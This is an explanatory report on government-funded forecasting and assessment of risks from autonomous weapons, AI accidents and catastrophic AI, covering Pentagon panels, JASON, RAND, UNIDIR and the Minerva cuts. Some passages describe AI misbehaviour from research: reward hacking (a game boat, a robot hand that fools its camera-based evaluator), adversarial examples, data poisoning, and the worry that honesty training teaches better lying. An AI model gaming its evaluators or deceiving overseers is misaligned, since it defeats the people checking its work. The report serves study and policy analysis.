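# Government-funded forecasting and assessment of risks from autonomous weapons and AI accidents

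## Who pays for this work and what it asks

Governments fund research to predict how autonomous weapons and other systems that use artificial intelligence (AI) might fail, widen a war or cause a catastrophe. Expert panels write reports, forecasters estimate the probabilities of future events, researchers run war games in which some of the forces are machines, and engineers test weapons and AI models to find out how they break. Defence ministries commission much of this work, and intelligence agencies, foreign ministries and specialised AI institutes pay for some of the rest. The results inform national rules on weapons and the talks that states hold in Geneva under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons.

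### Autonomous weapons, accidents and misuse

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. This is essentially the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US policy known as Directive 3000.09. For example, a warship's defensive gun in automatic mode tracks incoming missiles and fires at them without waiting for a sailor's order. The definition includes weapons that operators can watch and override, but not a homing missile that an operator fires at a particular aircraft, because a person chose the target. The department calls such weapons semi-autonomous. Not everyone uses this definition. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one can agree on what the term means, so two studies with "autonomous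 weapons" in the title may deal with different machines.

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes by behaving in a way its designers and users did not intend. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lists real cases known at the time, including police arresting the wrong person after a facial-recognition system reported a false match, crashes of self-driving cars, and a hospital algorithm that may have given patients of colour worse care. In misuse, someone deliberately uses a system to cause harm, as when an attacker sends a swarm of drones or a government uses algorithms to discriminate by race. Better testing can prevent accidents but does much less to prevent misuse.

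War blurs the distinction between accidents and deliberate harm, because an enemy has good reason to make the other side's systems go wrong. In one of Arnold and Toner's invented scenarios, insurgents steal the code of an American targeting system and work out which painted patterns it will read as "enemy". They paint those patterns on school buses, and analysts who trust the system order strikes that kill 140 children, which the insurgents intended but the Air Force did not. The Department of Defense covers such cases by defining "failure" broadly enough to include jamming, decoys and cyber-attacks as well as coding errors and human mistakes. Its policy is meant to limit "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack, including unacceptable collateral damage. The stated goal is an acceptable level of such events rather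 than the lowest possible one, since the lowest could be achieved by a weapon that never fired. A failure rate from a Pentagon test and a count of accidents in a civilian database therefore measure different things.

### Three kinds of failure

Arnold and Toner sort AI failures into those of robustness, specification and assurance, a scheme they took from the safety team at the AI company DeepMind. Their paper predates ChatGPT, but the scheme is still useful because it classifies failures by cause, whatever the type of model.

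A system lacks robustness if unusual inputs make it malfunction. Machine-learning systems learn from examples and are prone to err when conditions differ, even subtly, from those in the training data, a problem engineers call distributional shift. In one well-known experiment, researchers made image-recognition systems ignore stop signs by putting a few stickers on the signs. In the paper's military scenario, an American missile-defence system mistakes a glare over the Bering Strait for a series of launches and fires interceptors without human approval. Chinese radar detects the interceptors, and commanders who think they are under attack order a retaliatory strike. Arnold and Toner modelled this partly on the Soviet false alarm of 1983, which ended harmlessly because an officer distrusted his computer.

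Specification fails when a system pursues something subtly different from what people wanted. Designers have to give a machine-learning system a rule, such as "label as few photos wrongly as possible", and for many tasks no simple rule captures everything that matters. In an example from the CSET paper, a power company's software varies the output of its plants minute by minute to profit from high prices during a heat wave. Its rule doesn't account for wear, so dozens of turbines break and the grid goes down. A related problem, reward hacking, occurs when a system meets its objective as written but not as intended. Researchers have seen a system controlling a boat in a video game learn to set the boat on fire because doing so earned points.

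In the third kind, a failure of assurance, people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Engineers could test many older automated systems exhaustively or set mathematical bounds on their behaviour. Modern AI has too many possible states for that, so testers check a sample of its decisions, which shows how it behaves on average but little about extreme cases. Operators are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. In Arnold and Toner's example, dispatchers do not intervene when a program sends ambulances from all over New York to a few hospitals in Queens, because its odd decisions have turned out well before.

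The paper also gives conditions that make severe accidents more likely:

- competitive pressure to deploy quickly;
- complex systems whose parts affect one another in opaque ways;
- machines that act too fast for anyone to intervene;
- untrained or distracted users;
- many copies of one model, all with the same flaw.

An army at war could meet all five at once, which is a reason to be cautious about estimating military accident rates from peacetime experience.

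### Forecasts and risk assessments

A forecast is an estimate of how likely a defined event is to happen by a given date. For example, a forecaster might give a 10% chance that some government will confirm before the end of 2028 that one of its autonomous weapons killed its own soldiers. Anyone can score the forecast once that date arrives. One result proves little, but with many forecasts, readers can check whether events the forecaster gave a 10% chance happen about a tenth of the time.

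A risk assessment is a structured judgment of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Puscas, in *AI and International Security*, a report for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), quotes the definition that the US standards agency NIST uses, in which risk is a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest composite is a product:

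risk = probability × consequence

An accident with a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing 100 people has the same expected toll, one death a year, as an accident with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Few governments would treat the two alike, but they can't tell them apart if an assessment reports only expected deaths.

The International Organization for Standardization defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", so what counts as a risk depends on whose objectives are considered. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adds that the risks of using AI should be weighed against the risks of not using it, which armies tend to take seriously. Puscas asks only how AI might make armed conflict more likely or otherwise harm international security.

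Risk assessments are harder to check than forecasts. If an assessor calls an accident "unlikely but severe" and none happens for ten years, the assessor may have been right, too pessimistic, or lucky. Some well-known studies are even less specific. Arnold and Toner describe how accidents might unfold and call their scenarios plausible, but they give no probabilities, so readers cannot tell how much to worry about them.

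### The five questions

Whatever their method, the studies mostly try to answer one or more of these questions:

1. How fast will AI capability grow?
2. How often will the systems fail?
3. Will they escalate conflicts, that is, make them more intense or wider, whether or not anyone intends it?
4. Who else will acquire them?
5. Could AI cause a global catastrophe?

The middle three match the main headings in Puscas's report fairly closely. The report first covers risks in the technology (safety, cybersecurity and the way people interact with machines) and then risks to global security (miscalculation, escalation and the spread of weapons). Other researchers classify the risks differently. Puscas cites a 2020 RAND study that divides them into ethical and legal, operational, and strategic risks, and a 2023 British study that groups them by the stage of a system's life at which they arise, from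 design to long-term use.

The answers to these questions depend on one another. Puscas points out that a malfunction can quickly lead to miscalculation between states and then to escalation, so an estimate of escalation risk depends on an accurate failure rate. The first question affects all the others, because a failure rate measured on this year's system may not hold for its successor. Founders Pledge's *Autonomous weapon systems and military artificial intelligence (AI) applications report*, written to advise philanthropic donors, links weapons to the fifth question. It says that faster decisions, automation bias and military competition over AI could each raise the chance of a war between great powers, including a nuclear one.

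### Six channels of public money

Some of the money goes to research centres under contract. In the United States, a federally funded research centre is a private non-profit body that does long-term research for a government agency. RAND runs several. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, another of these centres, used its own staff to study AI for defence, intelligence and homeland security, with particular emphasis on adversaries who disrupt AI systems or make them untrustworthy. Advisory boards work over shorter periods. A department asks outside experts to study a question and make recommendations. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published one such study, on autonomy, in 2016.

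Research agencies choose a technical problem and pay several teams to work on it. *Policy Roundtable Artificial Intelligence and International Security* mentions two such programmes, TrojAI and SAILS, in connection with data poisoning, in which an adversary slips false examples into a system's training data. Both are programmes of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency of the US intelligence services.

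Funding amounts are easiest to trace for university grants. The Pentagon's Minerva Research Initiative, which funded unclassified social science on national security, gave the University of Massachusetts Lowell two grants totalling $4.2 million, according to Webster, writing for the university. The philosopher Nicholas Evans received $2.7 million over three years to study how predictions about AI shape defence policy. The psychologist Neil Shortland received $1.5 million over the same period to study how giving machines life-and-death decisions affects soldiers and public opinion.

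Outside the United States, ministries often support independent institutes. Puscas's report lists the Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Switzerland and Microsoft as funders of UNIDIR's technology programme. It gives no amounts, and the money went to the whole programme, so no single state paid for the report. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, De Spiegeleire, Maas and Sweijs (2017) thank the Dutch defence ministry for supporting the research programme at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies that included their study.

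The newest way governments fund this work is by employing researchers in their own institutes. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its staff test advanced AI models directly.

Total spending is hard to calculate, since even Minerva's yearly budget is uncertain. Social Science Space's *Minerva Initiative Seems Likely to Avoid Untimely Death* (2020) puts it at $11.4 million for the 2020 fiscal year. Foundation for Freedom Online's *Former Pentagon Minerva Initiative Researcher Compares Conservative Narratives to Foreign Propaganda*, from a campaign group hostile to the programme, cites a National Academies review that put it at $20–22 million a year at about the same time, and adds that the Pentagon never published an exact total. The two estimates may cover different funds. Figures for single grant rounds are firmer. The Department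 of Defense (2023) reports $18 million for 11 teams, and its *DOD Awards $20.8M in Grants for Projects to Support Research* reports $20.8 million for 15 teams. These grants average about $1.5 million a team, and AI was only one subject among many.

Figures like these can't be added up to a national total for research on AI risk, because a research centre's contract may cover dozens of subjects and the cost of testing a weapon may be part of the weapon's budget. Two outside judgments suggest that the total has been small. Arnold and Toner of CSET wrote in 2021, before the AI institutes were founded, that the US government and industry spent billions a year on AI research and almost none of it on safety. Founders Pledge calls the risks of AI-enabled warfare "under-studied and under-funded", though it was making a case to donors.

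The public evidence also comes mostly from the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* lists ten states that invest heavily in military AI: the United States, Australia, China, India, Iran, Israel, South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United Kingdom. For most of them, outsiders can learn far more about the weapons than about any official study of how they might fail.

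### Why "government-funded" needs checking

*Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, by Gregory Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard's Belfer Center, compares AI with earlier military technologies. Allen and Chan name the director of IARPA as their client but thank Harvard bodies for the funding. In August, The Washington Times (2017) correctly described the report as written for the director, from which a reader would naturally conclude that US intelligence had paid for it. The study belongs in this field because an intelligence agency wanted the answer, but it is weak evidence of what the agency was willing to pay for.

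Whoever pays for a study does not necessarily dictate its findings. De Spiegeleire and colleagues state that the views in their Dutch study are theirs alone, and Puscas says the same in work for UNIDIR. Such disclaimers are standard, and they do not establish whether funding influences which questions researchers study. Scholars who spoke to Inside Higher Ed about Minerva disagreed on how much that influence mattered. Jacob Shapiro of Princeton, who had worked on three of its grants, thought the programme had pushed research in "slightly different directions" and increased the amount of work on conflict. Zackariah Mampilly of the City University of New York worried about how far Pentagon priorities had shaped the social science that gets done.

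Evans's project would have quantified part of this dispute. As Webster describes the plan, the team would use a language model to tag about 50,000 articles on the future of AI by their authors' nationality, field, method and source of funding, to see which kinds of scholar predict utopia and which predict disaster. The team would also interview influential officials to find out which predictions those officials relied on when they made policy.

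### The end of Minerva

On 7 March 2025 the Pentagon announced that it was scrapping its social science research. The Department of Defense's *Pentagon Culls Social Science Research, Prioritizes Fiscal Responsibility* (2025) reports 91 discontinued studies and an expected saving of more than $30 million in the first year. It does not mention Minerva. The ten projects it lists as examples have titles about subjects such as climate, migration and extremism, and it mentions AI only as something to buy, in systems for "enhanced battlefield awareness". The decision seems to have been abrupt, since the deadline in the Department of Defense's call for new Minerva applications had passed just a week earlier.

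*Save the Minerva Research Initiative — Again* (Evans, 2025) reported that the programme had closed entirely and that Evans's team had lost three projects, including the Army-funded one on AI policy. The department told the team that the work "no longer effectuates the program's goals or agency priorities". Evans is an interested party, but some of his argument rests on other people's findings. The 2020 National Academies review found Minerva's research high in quality and useful to the Pentagon, and faulted the programme mainly for getting too little of it to the people who could use it. The White House had also proposed ending the programme's funding in 2020, when Social Science Space expected Congress to save it.

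More cuts came two weeks after the March announcement. Coote (2025) reported in *Defense Dept. cuts $580M in funding deemed wasteful* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ended grants worth $360 million, with social science again among the targets. According to the universities' association AAU, one of the grants was $9 million for "equitable" AI models. Hegseth said that he needed lethal AI models instead.

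The closure removed a source of money for university scholars who studied questions not closely tied to any weapons programme and whose results anyone could read. Official study of AI risk continued through the other American channels. The department has not returned to its earlier priorities since. Its research chief, Emil Michael, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) in May 2026 that his mandate was to deliver "battlefield-ready technology". In early December, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials were working to tight deadlines on a new command for autonomous warfare, which Hegseth had proposed two months before.

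## Expert panels and commissioned studies on autonomous weapons

People have to identify a possible failure before they can forecast it or test for it. Governments have paid panels of scientists and research institutes to do much of this work for autonomous weapons. The panels hear briefings, interview specialists and argue over drafts, then tell the sponsor what could go wrong and what to do about it.

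### How a study gets made

A Pentagon panel starts work when a senior official sends it a task. The Defense Science Board has 48 members, chosen for their standing in science, technology and military affairs, according to its account of its first 60 years. For each task, it forms a group of its own members and other experts. The group briefs officials on its conclusions and delivers a written report with findings, recommendations and a suggested plan for carrying them out.

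A sponsor can influence a study's result from the start through the wording of the task. The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) began with a March 2010 memo from the under secretary who oversaw weapons buying. He asked for opportunities for "more aggressive application of autonomy" and a roadmap to realise its battlefield potential as quickly as possible. He also asked what new vulnerabilities an enemy might exploit, but not whether some uses should be off limits. The task force concluded that the department was using too little autonomy, which may be correct but was also the conclusion the memo's wording favoured.

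The choice of members and witnesses matters too. Three of the task force's ten ordinary members worked for the arms makers Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems. Defence contractors gave six of the 24 briefings, and the trade association for unmanned vehicles gave another, on "Removing Systemic Barriers to Autonomous Systems". Nearly all the other briefings came from the armed services and defence research offices. No humanitarian or arms-control group appears on the list. Contractors are worth hearing from because they know the machines best, but they also have a commercial interest in selling them.

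The Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) had a wider range of briefers, including two think-tank specialists on robotic warfare, Paul Scharre and Peter Singer. The briefers also included Frank Kendall, the under secretary whose office had asked for the study, and Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defense.

Review and clearance come last, and they can take longer than the research. *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2020), a RAND study for the US Air Force, reported work finished in September 2018. Independent reviewers and Air Force experts went over the draft that October. The report became public only in March 2020, with a warning in its preface that it no longer described the current state of the subject. Sponsors' experts catch mistakes, particularly about weapons that outsiders know little about. They can also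 object to a finding before anyone else has seen it, and readers of the final text can't tell whether they did.

### Two panels in favour of more autonomy

The 2012 task force thought the Pentagon was neglecting even well-proven functions, such as automatic landing and flying back to base when communications fail. It blamed poor design, badly coordinated research and rushed deployment in recent wars. Troops had often learned to use unmanned systems while in combat, and the autonomous technology in use at the time had bypassed formal testing because commanders needed it quickly.

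The panel traced many failures to trade-offs that designers make without noticing. Tuning a system for expected situations makes it more precise in them but also more brittle, so it fails badly when conditions change. Making its planning more efficient may lock it into a wrong plan. The Defense Science Board linked brittle designs to deaths from friendly fire, citing research that included a study of the Patriot air-defence missile after the 2003 Iraq war.

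The task force also advised the department to abandon numbered "levels of autonomy", which Pentagon-funded researchers had spent years defining. An aircraft can navigate by itself while a person controls its sensors, and the division of work can change during a mission, so one number for the whole machine is misleading. The task force wanted designers to state which decisions the computer would make at each stage and which the operator would. Its other main recommendations were new testing methods and closer tracking of enemy systems.

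Four years later the board saw "both substantial operational benefits and potential perils" in autonomy. According to C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), the board urged the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, strengthen demand from military users and widen the range of technology available to them. One of the board's 26 recommendations was a system that could draw up the master plan for a day's air attacks within an hour. At the time, this planning took staff 12 hours and could occupy 40 to 50 people for a large operation.

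The 2016 Defense Science Board report covers failure in more depth than its recommendations suggest. Its chapter on trust explains that a machine may use different sensors from its human teammates, reason in ways they can't follow, or have a different goal. The board gave the example of airliner accidents in the 1990s in which the crew were trying to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was trying to abort the landing. Software that keeps learning can also change until the tests it passed before deployment no longer cover its behavior. The board therefore recommended testing throughout a system's life. Because of the danger of "high-regret outcomes", it also wanted "red teams", groups that play the enemy, to attack each design from concept to deployment.

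The Federation of American Scientists' *Autonomous Military Technology at a "Tipping Point"* observed that the board had not considered catastrophic failures in any depth. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the board discussed fully autonomous lethal systems for offensive use but made no specific recommendation about them. It did propose an experiment with a minefield of autonomous lethal underwater vehicles. The board also advised officials to "anticipate cultural objections to the use of autonomy", treating the objections more as an obstacle to adoption than as possible evidence about risk.

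Inside Defense reported that in June 2018 the Pentagon's research chief told the board to study "counter autonomy": the threat that autonomous systems posed to American forces, the gaps in American capability, and possible requirements for new weapons.

### JASON and the limits of verification

JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists that advises the US government, studied more technical questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most mental tasks. Its sponsor, the Pentagon's research and engineering office, wrote that the Defense Department "must develop the science base" for AGI. The office asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had happened and whether anyone could verify that such systems would work as intended. A member of the office's staff arranged the briefings, which took place over three days in summer 2016. All were unclassified,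 and none covered weapons under development.

JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) advised the department to keep its AGI research "modest" and put more effort into turning ordinary AI into a proper engineering discipline. It also called existing verification methods immature. The sponsor's wording had invited a different answer, so framing a question evidently doesn't guarantee the reply a sponsor seems to want, at least from a panel whose members don't depend on the programme under discussion.

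The most useful part of the study explains why neural networks, the learning systems behind most modern AI, are hard to certify. Engineers can use their usual methods to check the code that runs a network, but not the millions or billions of numerical weights the network acquires in training. Two networks trained differently for the same job will end up with different weights and will probably disagree in rare cases, which are often the ones that matter for a weapon.

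JASON illustrated the problem with a well-known experiment on a picture of a panda. A network identified the animal correctly with 57.7% confidence. The researchers then calculated which small change to the pixels would push the network most directly towards the answer "gibbon", and added a faint trace of it:

altered picture = original picture + 0.007 × calculated change

The altered picture still looks like a panda to a person, but the network classified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. A colour picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels consists of three million numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space with three million dimensions. Pictures of animals fill only tiny, intricately shaped regions of that space, and JASON argued that there will always be pockets where the network is wrong. An enemy needs to find only one such pocket, and testers can easily miss it if they check only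 a sample of inputs.

JASON concluded that mistakes of this kind might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in military ones. It suggested making the network one component of a larger system and using conventional software to supervise it. It also wanted testers to look for unexpected weaknesses beyond the expected conditions.

### From technical failure to strategy

Allen and Chan's Belfer Center study, also from 2017, examined the machines' effect on world politics. It compared them with nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technologies, and looked at how governments had managed each. Allen and Chan recommended that the United States preserve its technological lead, support peaceful uses and reduce the risk of catastrophe. Historical comparison is a good way to find policies that governments have overlooked, but a less reliable way to predict accidents, because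 the forecast depends heavily on which precedent one picks.

The Air Force's director of intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance resources sponsored RAND's study. RAND carried it out through Project AIR FORCE, its federally funded research centre for the service. Morgan's team interviewed 29 experts, reviewed American, Chinese and Russian material, and put 26 questions about military AI to some 2,500 Americans online. The team also consulted classified sources to avoid mistakes about foreign programmes, but published nothing from them.

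The sponsor asked, among other questions, whether ethical limits in China, Russia or the United States created a weakness that an opponent could exploit. Morgan and colleagues found no specific weakness, but they did find a range of dangers that all three countries had reason to fear. Operational risks included unreliable systems, hacking and unexpected behaviour when systems interact. Strategic risks included the spread of weapons, a greater likelihood of war and the escalation of existing wars. They also warned that competition could produce a "race to the bottom", with states fielding systems before making them safe.

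The survey respondents mostly wanted a person to authorise lethal attacks, but they became more willing to allow autonomous weapons if American forces were losing, especially to an enemy that was using them. The team recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so the results are a rough guide to national opinion. Still, they suggest that public opposition may be weakest when a war is going badly, which is when restraint would matter most.

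RAND mainly advised the United States to stay at the forefront of military AI while taking precautions. It said operators should normally approve each use of lethal force and should always have an override, but that American forces should be able to use fully autonomous weapons if an adversary began to do so. That is a reasonable military precaution, but if both sides follow the same rule, a mistaken report that the enemy has removed its human operators could lead each side to remove its own. RAND also recommended confidence-building measures with China and Russia, which could make such a mistake less likely.

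### The National Security Commission and the case against a ban

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence authorization act, the annual law that sets US defence policy. Its chair was Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and its vice-chair was Robert Work, who as deputy secretary of defense had briefed the Science Board's 2016 study. The commission consulted officials, companies and researchers, and invited public comments. The main recommendation of its final report, published in March 2021, was that the United States invest enough in AI to stay ahead of China.

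The commissioners accepted that unchecked use of autonomous weapons around the world could cause unintended escalation and make crises less stable. But they opposed a global ban, arguing that states could not agree on what to prohibit and that no one had a reliable way to verify compliance. They also expected that Russia and China would not keep any promise they made. They thought that well-tested weapons could comply with the laws of war if a human commander authorised their use, and that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure this for American weapons. Instead of a ban, they proposed talks with Russia and China on crisis stability, and a public commitment by all three countries that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons.

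Five months before the commission made its final argument, three private organisations had put a different case to it. *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020), by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence, warned that autonomous weapons could reach terrorists and other non-state groups, and could provoke a "flash war". It also warned that other countries might regard large swarms of armed drones as weapons of mass destruction. The groups wanted the president to order the State Department to assess international regulation of autonomous weapons, "including their possible prohibition", but did not ask for an immediate ban. They also wanted the commissioners to publish any disagreements on the subject that they could not resolve.

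Some of the evidence favours the commission. RAND's researchers noted that China had proposed a ban but defined the weapons so narrowly that the ban would probably not have constrained its own programme. The critics point out in their submission that an adversary's AI is harder to assess than its conventional forces. That is a reason to fear an arms race, but also to doubt that inspectors could enforce a treaty, since a drone with its autonomous mode switched off may look the same as one without such a mode.

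The commissioners' confidence in American testing is harder to justify. In 2012 the Science Board found that systems in the field had bypassed formal testing, and in 2016 it called for a new approach to testing software that learns. JASON judged verification immature. In 2021 the commission itself was still recommending more work on how to test AI, which suggests that the Pentagon had not solved these problems. Even perfect testing of American weapons would not address the critics' main worries, such as a terrorist group acquiring a copy or a foreign radar crew misreading a swarm.

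The prediction that Russia and China would make only empty promises is also too broad. Morgan's team doubted that Beijing was sincere about human dignity but thought that both governments genuinely feared weapons that were unreliable or easy to hack, as well as decision software that did not account for the danger of escalation. An agreement that serves each side's interest requires less trust. The commissioners used much the same reasoning when they proposed a common commitment on nuclear weapons. Their case is therefore good against a comprehensive ban that depends on verification but much weaker against narrower rules.

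### Studies for several governments

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, began publishing on autonomous weapons in 2014 and released a paper specifically on accidents and unintentional risk in 2016. Its 2023 study by Puscas has a different purpose from the American reports. It is the first stage of a project on confidence-building measures, which are steps, such as exchanging information, that reduce mistrust between states. Puscas mapped the risks so that governments could later decide which to address.

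Puscas interviewed seven experts and asked four others to review the text. The resulting scheme of ways that AI could affect a crisis lists forecasting tools and the use of language models in intelligence work under miscalculation, and disinformation and nuclear risks under escalation. Even an army without autonomous weapons might therefore misjudge a crisis, because bad AI software could mislead the people who decide whether to fight. Puscas deliberately did not rank the risks or recommend measures against them, which leaves the decisions to states but gives a government with limited time little help in choosing where to start.

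In a 2017 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen examined how much autonomy existing military systems had and what they used it for. They found that systems able to select and attack targets by themselves were already in use, mainly to defend ships, bases and vehicles against incoming weapons. Their inventory of what these systems can do is a useful check on panels that treat autonomous weapons as a future problem, but it doesn't measure how often the systems go wrong.

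The Dutch government launched the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain at a 2023 summit in The Hague. The commission's report, *Responsible by Design*, published in September 2025, calls for legal and ethical responsibility to shape a system from its design onwards. By then the subject had widened from weapons that fire by themselves to AI throughout military decision-making, as it had in Puscas's study.

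### Does autonomy make accidental war more likely?

What a panel says about accidental war depends partly on whether its sponsor asked about it. The two Science Board studies, whose sponsor wanted to use more autonomy, concentrated on missions and the people who carry them out. They discussed friendly fire and loss of control in battle but did not work out how a malfunction might start a war. JASON's sponsor asked about technology. The groups at RAND, the National Security Commission and UNIDIR had broader remits and identified unintended escalation as a risk. None of them concluded that autonomy would make accidental war less likely overall.

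Speed is central to concerns about autonomous weapons. In 2016 the Science Board listed faster decisions among the main benefits of autonomy, because they would let American forces act before an enemy could respond. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, Future of Life Institute and Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence described the danger when both sides have that advantage. One side's system reacts to an ambiguous movement, the other's reacts in turn, and the exchange escalates before commanders understand how it began. They called this a "flash war" in their submission, and it can happen even when each machine follows its instructions correctly.

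Another risk is that a defensive system mistakes a harmless object for an attack, or that a commander takes a malfunction for a deliberate order. The second error is possible even if only one side has autonomous weapons, because the other side still has to guess whether an attack was intended. JASON's panda example shows that a network can be highly confident and wrong, so a confidence score may be a poor guide to whether an attack is real.

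The Science Board also asked whether leaders would be "less deterred from pursuit of foreign policy objectives" if machines could spare soldiers' lives. A war that started this way would be deliberate, but more frequent deployments would create more encounters in which an accident could happen.

Autonomous systems may also reduce some risks of accidental war. The board expected them to give commanders better organised and more current information, which could help them recognise a false alarm. Losing an unmanned aircraft may also create less pressure to retaliate than losing a crew. RAND's researchers thought that the emphasis on central control in China and Russia might make their leaders especially wary of software that could escalate a conflict. Both the benefits and the dangers are plausible, but none of the panels estimated their relative size. The studies give good reasons to think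 that autonomy creates new ways for a war to start by accident, but they do not establish that the total risk has risen. A rise seems likely if machines can respond to one another faster than people can intervene.

### What agreement among experts is worth

The panels expect learning systems to fail in unfamiliar conditions, consider testing inadequate, and want operators to understand their machines and be able to stop them. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had reached it separately, but several people contributed to more than one study. Robin Murphy and James Shields led the 2012 task force and sat on the 2016 one. Scharre briefed the 2016 study, gave RAND an interview and wrote the article that the three private groups cited on flash war. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich spoke to both JASON and RAND. Puscas interviewed Andrew Lohn, who co-wrote the RAND report,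 and his co-author Benjamin Boudreaux reviewed her report.

In a small field, it is normal and not improper for the same people to contribute to more than one report. But if they overlook something, several reports may omit it. An idea can also seem well established because one specialist has explained it to three panels.

Wide agreement that something could happen also does not establish how likely it is. RAND's team counted how often each risk came up in 24 of its interviews, which is a fair measure of what worried those experts, but a vivid danger may come up often and still be rare. To estimate its probability, researchers would need to know how many similar systems were operating, for how long and with what failures, and few of the panels had such records. CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018), written under a US government contract, set out to compare the actual risks of military AI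 with the ones people commonly discuss, which is hard to do in numbers without a history of use.

In an earlier study, the same research centre wrote that no one could predict how AI would evolve, but that the Pentagon could anticipate many of the conceptual, technical and operational challenges (CNA, 2017). JASON's report supports this view. Its explanation of why neural networks fail is still useful, and engineers still cannot guarantee how a large network will respond to every input. Its view of AGI has held up much less well. In 2017 the panel saw no sign of a revolution in general-purpose AI and advised the Pentagon to invest accordingly, but general-purpose language models made that judgment outdated within a few years.

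## Government assessments of catastrophic risk from AI

Pentagon panels mostly studied machines that might fail in battle or start a war. In December 2022 Congress asked the much broader question of how likely it is that a disaster will seriously damage human civilization in the next 30 years, and included AI among the possible causes. Britain and the US State Department have also paid for assessments of advanced AI, and their conclusions differ on how seriously to take the possibility that people could lose control of it.

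### What Congress ordered

Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of that year's defence authorization act. It defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that would "significantly harm or set back human civilization" worldwide, and an existential risk as one that could end in human extinction. The Act required the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to organise an assessment of these risks with officials from across the government, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff and NASA. The first report was due within a year, with a new one every ten years.

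Congress asked for expert estimates of the total risk over 30 years, with separate figures for likelihood and consequences, and for a judgment on whether the risk was likely to rise or fall over the next ten years. It asked for estimates of individual threats only "where reasonably feasible and credible", so assessors could omit numbers they didn't trust. The Act names pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes and sudden climate change. It refers to AI only indirectly, as one of the "emerging technologies" that could cause harm by design or by accident.

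Homeland Security's science directorate gave the work to the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center, a federally funded research centre that RAND runs for the department. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan et al., 2024) compares AI with the five threats named in the Act. Researchers Nidhi Kalra and Emily Lathrop were responsible for the AI assessment.

### How RAND's team worked

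The researchers relied on published, unclassified literature. On 11 September 2023 they searched research databases for English-language work published since January 2013, combining each threat with terms for risk assessment and global catastrophe. In the main database, Web of Science, they found 251 items on extreme climate change, 178 on asteroids and comets, 114 on nuclear war, 108 on pandemics, 88 on AI and 16 on supervolcanoes. They found another 16 on AI in an index of preprints, which are papers released before peer review. That is few for a field that publishes so much of its work as preprints, so the search may have missed a lot of relevant work.

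The team then answered the same questions about each threat. It began with the processes that could lead to disaster, which it called pathways, and then considered the consequences in four categories: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health or control over one's surroundings. The team estimated deaths only by order of magnitude, from "millions or fewer" to "billions or more". It included the other categories because a disaster that killed relatively few people could still be a catastrophe if it stopped society from functioning.

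The researchers also rated how well each step from the first event to a possible extinction is understood. They had high confidence that people would recover from a non-catastrophic event, medium confidence in what scientists know about recovery from catastrophes, and low confidence in almost everything about the collapse of civilization. Low confidence here means that new research could easily change their assessment, not that the probability is low.

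Finally, Willis and colleagues charted the threats by the geographic extent of the damage and the quality of the evidence. A small asteroid would do regional damage that scientists understand well, so the team recommended ordinary emergency planning for it. AI appears on the chart twice, once for its effect on other dangers and once for "unaligned" AGI, which would have goals that conflict with people's. The evidence on AI was weak, and for such threats the team recommended scenario planning, exercises and strategies that governments can change as they learn more.

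### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Kalra and Lathrop argued mainly that AI makes other dangers worse, "like pouring gas on a fire". They reasoned that AI acts through people's decisions and the systems it influences, rather than destroying things directly as an asteroid or a bomb does. A malicious person might use it to plan an attack, or it might steer an important system in a direction nobody wanted.

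For the second possibility, they borrowed Arnold and Toner's categories of specification and robustness failures and added examples. In a 2017 experiment, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robot hand to grab a ball. A person watched through a camera and rewarded success. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grab and earned the reward. Training a system to be honest can fail in a similar way, because an evaluator can punish only the lies it detects, so the system may become better at lying.

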